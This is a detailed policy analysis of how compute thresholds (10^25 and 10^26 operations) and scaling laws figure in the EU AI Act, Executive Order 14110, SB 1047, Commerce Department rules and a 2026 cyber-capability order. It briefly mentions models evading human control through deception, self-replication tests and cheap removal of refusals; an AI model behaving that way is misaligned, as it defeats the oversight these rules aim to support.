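# Scaling-law reasoning in the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and California SB 1047

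## Training compute, scaling laws and legal thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In 2023 and 2024, lawmakers in Europe and the United States began to use thresholds on this number, called compute thresholds, to decide which models deserve oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^26. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost. The case for compute thresholds rests partly on scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's prediction error to its size, training data and training compute, and partly on the fact that compute is easy to count.

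### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of the NVIDIA A100, an AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second at its peak, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. Executive Order 14110 used both measures, with one threshold for the number of operations used to train a model and another for the speed of a computing cluster.

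A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. To make one prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

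C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, still calls it the standard approximation.

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (D), so 6ND is about 3 × 10^23 operations. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 3.14 × 10^23, leaving out the attention operation, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the total. The EU AI Act's threshold is therefore about 32 times GPT-3's training compute, and the thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 are about 320 times.

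In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters process each token, so N in the rule must count only those active parameters. *UberWeb* lists Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold. The multiplier changes for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model generates answers and training strengthens the good ones. Generating the text takes two operations per parameter per token, in addition to the six for learning from it, and some setups also run a reference model for comparison, which takes two more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses a multiplier of eight or ten.

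Another way to estimate training compute, which requires no knowledge of the model, is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, typically 20% to 60%. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on 23 estimates in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper. The methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This difference matters little for a threshold set at a round power of ten, unless a model's compute is close to the threshold.

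### What the scaling laws established

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and recorded the loss of each, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell smoothly as models, datasets and compute grew. The finer points of a model's shape, such as its depth and width, made little difference. With compute put to its best use, the relation between loss L and compute C was

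L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold therefore reduces the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). The next tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by another 11%. The returns diminish quickly, but regularly enough that a developer could use small models to forecast the loss of a large one.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected the 2020 paper's advice on how to spend a given amount of compute. The 2020 paper recommended using most of a larger compute budget to train a larger model, but results from about 400 new training runs indicated that parameters and tokens should increase in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier result to the small size of most of the models in the 2020 experiments and to a fixed-length training schedule, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

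The 2020 formula alone could not predict the effect of training with 10^25 or 10^26 operations, the legal thresholds. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their equations contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and wrote that the most obvious reading was that the scaling laws break down at or before that point. They put the uncertainty at about a factor of ten either way, and even the upper end is just below 10^25. The contradiction arose from how little data their recipe called for, which the 2022 paper revised, so it did not imply that progress would stop there.

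### Three steps from compute to risk

Lawmakers want to find models that could do serious harm, but training compute is only indirectly related to that risk. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss (a model's prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Scaling laws support only the first correlation, between compute and loss.

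Compute predicts loss only for a given way of training, and only if the developer uses the compute sensibly. Hoffmann and colleagues built the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla to test their finding, and it beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a large range of tasks with the same compute. Better methods and data also lower the loss that developers can reach with a given amount of compute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), at the evaluation group METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under the 2020 formula, steady growth in compute would produce a steady decline in loss, so it can hardly explain this acceleration by itself. The formula describes pretraining, the long first run on a large body of text. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators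 to count only that run, partly because the existing scaling laws did not cover the compute used in later stages such as fine-tuning.

Lower loss has broadly gone with better models, but no law relates loss to capability. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on the tasks people care about, and they warned that smooth progress in loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes loss as a measure for comparing developers. But Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according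 to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. For reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated in November 2026 that capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier. Erben and colleagues concluded that compute correlates weakly with combined performance across many tasks and is an unreliable predictor of performance on any one of them.

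No formula connects capability to risk either. Harm depends on who wants to misuse a model, whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, and how well institutions cope. Some dangers shrink as models improve, because an accurate and robust model fails less often. Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell whether improvement reduces risk more than it increases it. A law could instead set its threshold directly on capability or risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regard risk as the ideal measure in theory, but consider estimates of it too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. US aviation rules can require the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight hour, but no one can yet produce a comparable figure for an AI model with any confidence.

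### Reasons that do not depend on scaling laws

A legislature can choose a compute threshold without accepting scaling-law reasoning. Developers know a model's planned parameter count (N) and dataset size (D), so they can estimate its training compute as 6ND before training begins. Erben and colleagues think developers would typically know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run whether it will cross a threshold. A regulator can therefore use a compute threshold to impose duties during training, such as protecting the model against theft, whereas a capability test requires a model to test.

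Outsiders can also check the compute count. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long without seeing the model's design or data. But Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the legal authority to demand those records.

Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price for chips and excluding staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms. This protection weakens over time because the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled roughly every two years.

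Heim and Koessler list another advantage, that compute is hard to game, and this one does depend on scaling laws. A developer who reduces compute to stay below the threshold gives up capability only if compute drives capability.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) interpreted efforts to regulate frontier AI in the United States, the EU, Britain and China as resting largely on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs lead to more advanced capabilities. The compute thresholds fit that interpretation, but they would fit equally well if the drafters had merely wanted something countable. Only stated reasons can settle which explanation is right, and their weight depends on where they appear in the legal record.

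### Where a law gives its reasons

| Kind of text | What it contains | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Operative provision | Duties, definitions and thresholds, in the articles of an EU regulation or the sections of a US statute | Binding once in force |
| Recital | Reasons, in a numbered paragraph of an EU law's preamble | Guides the reading of the articles; creates no duties and cannot override an article |
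| Legislative finding | The facts on which a US legislature says it acts, inside the bill itself | Creates no duties by itself; courts consult it for the law's purpose |
| Committee analysis | An explanation of a bill that legislative staff write for members before a vote | Not law; courts may treat it as evidence of intent where the wording is unclear |
| Implementing guidance | An agency's account of how it will apply the law | Shows what the agency intends to do; does not bind the courts |

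Unlike guidance, the formal rules that an agency issues under a statutory power bind companies. An executive order also has operative provisions, but it ranks below a statute. It directs federal agencies, reaches private companies only through powers the president already has, and lasts until a president revokes it.

An article of a law can state a compute threshold without explaining it, and any explanation tends to appear in a recital or a staff memo. The best evidence of what drafters believed about compute may therefore have little or no legal force. A committee analysis is also limited as evidence because it records how staff understood a bill, and the members who voted may have understood it differently. SB 1047 never became law, so its findings are evidence only of what its drafters were willing to write down.

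### Three uses of a number

Under Executive Order 14110, a company whose training run exceeded the compute threshold had to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. Exceeding the threshold did not establish how dangerous the model was.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning it holds until the provider shows that the model lacks such capabilities.

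SB 1047 made the compute threshold part of its definition of a "covered model", the bill's term for a model to which its duties would have applied. A developer whose model met the definition could not have rebutted that classification.

Heim and Koessler sensibly propose that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and less final its consequences should be. They compare compute thresholds to the EU's Digital Services Act, which classes platforms with 45 million monthly users as "very large" and requires them to assess their risks, even though user numbers don't measure harm. By that rule, a reporting trigger can rest on a weak link between compute and risk, because catching a harmless model mostly just creates paperwork. A presumption of high capability requires compute to predict loss, and loss to predict capability, at least roughly. How much evidence a definition needs depends on the duties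 attached to it. If those duties begin with testing the model, the threshold only selects which models to test, but if they restrict the developer regardless of the test results, the threshold has to serve as the measure of risk.

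## Executive Order 14110 and a threshold without a stated reason

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It covered hiring, housing, health care and civil rights as well as AI safety, and its compute thresholds take up only a few lines of section 4.2. The thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones. Section 3 of the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), describes the models of concern by what they can do, while section 4.2 describes them by how much compute was used to train them. The order does not explain why the number of operations should identify the dangerous models.

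### A definition without a compute figure

Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

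A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, gave a reason in CNAS's annotated copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, but modifying it afterwards to remove its refusals can cost a few hundred.

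Section 3(k) measures scale only by parameter count, which is a poor guide to training compute. GPT-3 easily passes the parameter test, though its training compute was far below 10^26 operations. Under the 6ND rule, a 10-billion-parameter model would need about 1.7 × 10^15 training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. In practice, any language model above the compute threshold will therefore also pass the parameter test.

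The order also required companies to report planned training, and the rest of the definition was no use for that. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 policy paper, acknowledges that no rigorous method can reliably predict whether a planned model will have broad and dangerous capabilities.

### The interim thresholds

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Under section 4.2(b), the Secretary had to define the technical conditions that would trigger those reports, and then update them regularly. Experts did not know how to define a sufficiently dangerous model, Scharre told the magazine Time, as Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reports. Until the Secretary acted, the reporting duties applied to:

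- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 such operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The word "potential" connects these numbers to section 3(k). A company whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report because the model might be a dual-use foundation model, and nobody had to decide first whether it was one. For that purpose, the drafters only needed to believe that dangerous capabilities are more likely in models trained with more compute.

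The order's unit is broader than the usual FLOP because it includes integer operations, so developers can't avoid the threshold by training with whole numbers. Section 3(m) also defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment", and an assignment can be as little as storing a number. A literal count would therefore exceed 6ND, but the order prescribes no method of counting.

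The order's opening sections offer no reason for the figures either. Section 1 refers to the speed at which AI capabilities are advancing, but not to what drives the advance. The policy principles in section 2 mention computing power once, as an asset that dominant firms might use against their competitors. Section 4.2 introduces all three figures without comparing them to any existing model, estimating costs or mentioning scaling laws.

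### A threshold a thousand times lower for biology

GPT-3's training compute was about three times the biological threshold. Developers would have had to report a new protein model trained with that much compute, but not a new text model. The drafters therefore cannot have believed that a given amount of compute carries the same risk regardless of the training data. The relation between compute and risk depends on the domain, and the 10^26 figure can only be a guess about general-purpose models.

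Tim Fist, who annotated this part of the order for CNAS, thought the lower threshold made a lot of sense because narrow biological models were a fairly clear route to serious harm in the near term. Fist cited a study in which researchers ran an AI drug-discovery system in reverse. This risk is a good argument for a separate threshold, though not for 10^23 in particular. The example also fits the clause badly, because systems that search for drug molecules typically learn from chemical structures, while the clause covers only models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins.

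The clause also fits poorly with the general definition in section 3(k), which requires broad data and a wide range of uses. Fist read the clause literally, as extending the reporting duty to narrow models. If a biological model also had to meet the general definition, the clause would have covered almost no models.

The word "primarily" leaves another gap. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 10^25 operations and uses 5% of them on biological sequences. That is 5 × 10^23 operations on biology, five times the biological threshold. But the developer doesn't have to report the model, because its training data isn't primarily biological and its total is only a tenth of the general threshold of 10^26. The thresholds can't show whether the model would be as capable in biology as a specialized one, which would have to be tested.

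### From cluster speed to training time

The model and cluster thresholds fit together. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days at its theoretical maximum. At 40% utilization, a realistic share of peak speed, the same run takes 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days, and at the 30% that Fist assumed it takes nearly 39. In other words, a cluster at the threshold could train a model at the threshold in roughly a month. The drafters may have chosen the two figures together for that reason, but none of them has said so in public.

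Fist estimated that a cluster at the threshold would have about 50,000 of the best AI chips of 2023 and around three times the computing capacity that OpenAI had probably used to train GPT-4. That is 2 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, which matches the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 with 8-bit numbers. With the more precise 16-bit numbers then common in training, an H100 runs at half that speed, so reaching the threshold would take 100,000 chips. The order doesn't specify a precision.

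Some press reports confused the two units. CIO Dive and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gave the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a million times the order's speed threshold for computing clusters.

A developer can also train a large model on a slower cluster by waiting longer. A cluster half as fast would take about two months at 40% utilization. Under section 4.2(b), the developer still had to report the model, because the model and cluster thresholds applied separately. But the order's rules for cloud companies covered a model only if it met both thresholds.

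### Assuming capability from compute

Section 4.2(c) concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies. It opened with a presidential finding about a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which dated from 2015. The finding had nothing to do with compute. Biden directed the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The Secretary was to determine the technical conditions a model would have to meet to be covered.

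Section 4.2(c)(iii) set an interim rule that a model "shall be considered to have" those potential capabilities if it requires more than 10^26 operations and is trained on a cluster that meets the 10^20 threshold.

Section 4.2(c)(iii) is the order's most direct step from compute to capability. Section 4.2(b) lists models that companies must report, and a reader can accept that list without believing anything about what the models can do. Section 4.2(c)(iii) instead treats the model itself as potentially useful for cyberattacks. It requires no test of the model and gives the customer and the cloud company no way to rebut the assumption. The words "potential" and "could" soften the claim, but the legal conclusion still depends only on the hardware and the amount of computation. The evidence is weakest for inferring a specific capability like this from compute, since the European study by Erben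 and colleagues found compute to be an unreliable predictor of performance on any single task.

The cluster condition makes the assumption harder to defend. Fist pointed out that the word "and" would let a foreign developer avoid the report by training an equally powerful model for longer on a smaller cluster. Two developers could train equivalent models with the same design, data and number of operations, yet only the model trained on the faster cluster would legally count as having potential cyber capabilities. Scaling laws do not include the machine's speed, so the clause makes little sense as a statement about capability.

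It makes more sense as a rule about which cloud customers to watch. American firms had at least 70% of the cloud market, according to Fist, and the government wanted to see whether foreign developers were using them to train dual-use models. A cloud company can easily notice a customer renting tens of thousands of linked chips. The consequence was also mild, since at a minimum the company had to report only the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

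### Where 10^26 came from

Officials did explain the threshold's purpose. Scharre attended a White House briefing and wrote in the annotated order that officials had aimed to capture future systems but not existing ones. Henshall adds that the next generation of leading models would probably cross the threshold, but this also comes from Scharre, so the two accounts are not independent. CIO Dive quotes an unnamed senior official as saying that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market". The official introduced this with "my understanding is", which suggests that the official had not personally worked out the figure. According to ABC News, people who drafted such rules later acknowledged that the thresholds were an imperfect starting point for distinguishing the best current systems from the next generation.

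Figures from the time fit this account. Leaked information suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Scharre put the doubling time for large models' compute at roughly ten months, and Henshall cites an estimate of six months from the research group Epoch. A fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings, so the compute of frontier models would grow from GPT-4's level to the threshold in about 23 months at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster rate.

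A regulator can set a threshold just above the frontier without any belief about what models can do at that threshold, because the argument can be that their capabilities are unknown. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a threshold above the frontier covers models with novel capabilities that are hard to predict.

The number had been circulating in Washington for months. In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the president of the research organization RAND, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggested 1,000 chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters as example thresholds. Two months later, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, changed the threshold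 for training runs to 10^26 operations and kept the other two. The change may be smaller than it looks. If bit operations are counted by multiplying the number of operations by the bit length of the numbers involved, as American export rules then did when rating chips, 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers.

Alstott (2023), a RAND colleague, repeated the figure six weeks before Biden signed the order. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* proposed security requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and described such models as "several times larger than any AI system made before".

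RAND also contributed to the order. A letter to Matheny from the committee's ranking Republican (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4. It also notes that a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is a partisan attack on the order and overstates its case. For example, it claims that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, but Alstott wanted independent assessments and suggested holding back models that failed them, and the order's reporting rules include neither. Still, Matheny's public testimony contains the same legal authority as the order, the same pairing of clusters with training runs, and the same 10^26 threshold. The number most likely reached the order through RAND, though the documents don't prove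 it.

Neither RAND witness derived the 10^26 figure in written testimony. Alstott told the senators that existing models could already help nonstate actors carry out biological attacks. If so, danger began below 10^26. *Frontier AI Regulation* comes closer to a derivation. Its appendix suggests 10^26 as an example of a threshold above which any foundation model might have dangerous capabilities. It argues that compute correlates empirically with the breadth and depth of what models can do, and so probably with the likelihood of dangerous capabilities too. This extends scaling-law reasoning from loss to risk. The paper also gives the main objection, which is that models below a fixed threshold become more dangerous as algorithms improve. One remedy it suggests is a threshold that falls according to a formula.

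But the paper explicitly stops short of a definite recommendation, and it reports no sign that any broadly capable model yet had sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Alstott thought existing models were already dangerous in at least one domain. Although they disagreed about where danger begins, they arrived at the same round number, which set a threshold above every model then known.

Cost may have been another reason for choosing the threshold. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, associated it with training runs of about $100 million and guessed that very few American companies had spent that much on a single run. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists as an advantage that developers with a lot of compute can afford to comply. But Clark wrote five months after the order, and none of the officials at the time gave cost as the reason.

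Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the scaling laws of 2018 to 2020 had convinced him that computing power was the "fulcrum". He singles out the 2020 scaling-laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues as probably the strongest technical signal. But he was mainly explaining the export controls on chips that the administration imposed in 2022. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank event, he describes the order as part of a "light touch" on AI and again stresses the importance of computing power, but he does not connect the order to computing power.

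Gregory Allen, the interviewer at that event, said of the export controls that officials must give the reasons the law requires for using a power, but not every reason they had in mind. The same applies to the order, so its lack of an explanation is weak evidence about what its drafters believed. Scaling laws probably influenced the decision to count compute at all, but they can't account for the choice of 10^26, because no point on their smooth curve stands out. None of these officials, witnesses or papers shows a calculation that ends at 10^26, and there is even less on record about 10^23.

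### What a company had to report

A company above the threshold had to keep the government informed about its current and planned training and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers. It had to disclose who owned and possessed the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how it secured them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to include results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their existence, location and total computing power.

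The order did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model. Scharre noted that it did not address what would happen if the government found a company's safety measures inadequate, and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Henshall that the consequences of a failed test were "totally unclear". The economist Samuel Hammond expected the government to block or even delete a dangerous model under the Defense Production Act. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, considered the disclosure requirement already "very aggressive" and doubted that the government could take action against a developer.

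The developer of a harmless model above 10^26 would therefore have had to complete some paperwork and disclose some sensitive information. Most of the affected companies were already working with the government voluntarily, according to Blanchard, but Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned that companies might keep their compute below the threshold if reporting put trade secrets at risk. The duties lasted only until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order in what Schwartz, a reporter at The Information, describes as a wider rollback of Biden's AI measures.

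Reporting placed a light burden on developers, and missing a dangerous model is a worse error than requiring an unnecessary report. Both points favored a lower threshold, which could have covered GPT-4 and its rivals, but the drafters chose a number that excluded every model on the market. One possible reason is caution about the order's legal authority, which Blanchard doubted. Another is a wish to spare existing products. The officials who briefed the press gave neither reason.

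## The Commerce Department's rules and the federal move to capability tests

A president can put a number in an executive order without explaining it, but federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule with their reasons and invite comments. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to replace the interim thresholds with its own, so the department's rules were the natural place to explain 10^26. Between January 2024 and January 2025, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, issued two relevant proposals and a rule on exports. One proposal left the number open, the other copied 10^26 from the order without justifying it, and the export rule used the figure again. In June 2026 the federal government turned to judging models by tests of their cyber capabilities.

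### Foreign customers of cloud companies

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Executive Order 14110 had assumed such potential in any model that needed more than 10^26 operations and a fast enough cluster to train. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) instead covers a model only if it meets the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or has other "technical parameters of concern", and also has capabilities that could aid or automate cyberattacks. The examples range from discovering software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation.

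A cloud company can hardly judge the capabilities of a model that its customer has not finished training. BIS planned to solve this by having the Secretary of Commerce publish binding technical conditions later. Its only example of such a condition was pre-training compute above a specified amount. Compute would therefore probably have again been the test in practice, with capability as its justification. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the definition could capture all sufficiently large models.

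BIS said it wanted to watch cloud customers because attackers can rent servers, abandon them and quickly move to others, and because large-scale computing infrastructure might let them train models that assist their attacks. But BIS did not explain, either in this background or in its discussion of the definition, why more training compute should make a model more useful for hacking.

The Department of Commerce (2024) defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This definition includes fine-tuning and makes no exception for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If the technical condition for reporting had counted only pre-training compute, a cloud company might have had to report a customer who briefly fine-tuned a very large downloaded model. The company could not have learned from its own records how much compute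 the original developer had used. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised to update the technical conditions as the technology developed, but did not suggest whether a compute threshold should rise or fall.

### Quarterly reports from developers

Commerce began collecting information from developers before it had a rule. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed quarterly reporting (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. BIS would then send questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

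BIS sought the information under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government study whether American industry can support the national defense. Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve their products further. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure against attack. It said the government also needed to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

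These reasons for learning about powerful models would apply equally if Commerce had identified the models in some other way. On the threshold, BIS wrote only that it had included the technical conditions specified in the order. The preamble doesn't mention scaling laws or claim that capability rises with compute. It comes closest when it refers to companies with "the computing hardware necessary to develop dual-use foundation models". This implies that building a powerful model requires compute, which is a weaker claim than that compute measures the model's power.

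The preamble's most informative remarks about 10^26 are in its analysis of the effect on small businesses. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It added that the order's threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". This supports officials' statements to reporters in 2023 that the threshold was meant to cover future systems. But BIS made the point to show that small companies would not face the paperwork, which it estimated would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year.

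BIS clarified that one multiplication followed by one addition would count as two operations, which is also the convention behind the 6ND estimate. For clusters, BIS kept the limit of 10^20 operations per second but specified speed "without sparsity", so the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros would not count. It also raised the networking condition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines sit in a single data center. It gave no reason for either change, and it still didn't specify the numerical precision. BIS left biological models, with their lower threshold of 10^23, to a separate survey.

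The binding part of the proposal would have required developers to report based on compute alone. It covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, whether or not the model met the definition of a dual-use foundation model, and open-weight developers would have had the same duties as everyone else.

The proposal expressly counts fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, as training, but it doesn't specify whether to add up the compute from each stage. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the order's threshold, which applied to all the compute used to train a model. The proposal's threshold applies to a training run, so if the two stages are separate runs, neither reaches it. This ambiguity would have mattered more as developers shifted compute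 toward the later stages.

BIS expected to update the thresholds as technology advanced, and it noted that the updates might limit how many more companies had to report, which implies raising the thresholds. A regulator must raise them over time to keep covering only a few leading companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, which is necessary to keep covering models with a given capability. BIS seems to have leaned toward covering only the leading companies, though it never discussed the choice.

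### Model weights as exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its third rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule tightened controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models (models whose developers keep the weights private). The new control applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

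This gave the number greater legal consequences than it had in the reporting proposal. A company that crosses a reporting threshold has to answer questions, but an export control can stop it from sending its model abroad without a license. Heim and Koessler suggest that a crude proxy should have light consequences. By that principle, an export control needs better evidence than a reporting requirement does that compute identifies the right models. The rule's official abstract describes the controls as necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests, which is a reason to restrict exports of dangerous models but doesn't explain why compute should identify them.

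Of the three rules, only this one was limited to closed models. The limit makes practical sense, since an export license can't stop the spread of weights that anyone can already download. It also means the rule did not treat training compute alone as enough reason to control a model. Two equally capable models trained with the same compute would have been treated differently under the rule if only one had published weights.

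### What the revocation did to the rules

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The revocation removed the instruction behind the rule, but BIS kept its general power under the Defense Production Act to survey companies and could still have asked developers for similar information.

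The cloud proposal rested on two executive orders. The requirement that American cloud companies verify their own foreign customers came from an order of January 2021. The reports on AI training and the requirement that foreign resellers verify their customers came from Biden's order, so its revocation undercut both.

The export rule, which included the control on model weights, did not depend on Biden's order because it amended existing export regulations, and it survived for another four months. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, as Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. But on May 13, BIS began to rescind the rule, told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

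### A classified test of cyber capabilities

The next major federal policy on frontier models was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the advanced hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, prompted the order (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), contains no compute threshold or parameter count.

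Section 3 of the order instead directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process that assesses AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The section also directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

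The definition was due within 60 days, by August 1 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline, but that the White House would not reveal its contents. The White House still had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers as an open question. The official's statement doesn't establish whether the NSA director had also settled the classified threshold.

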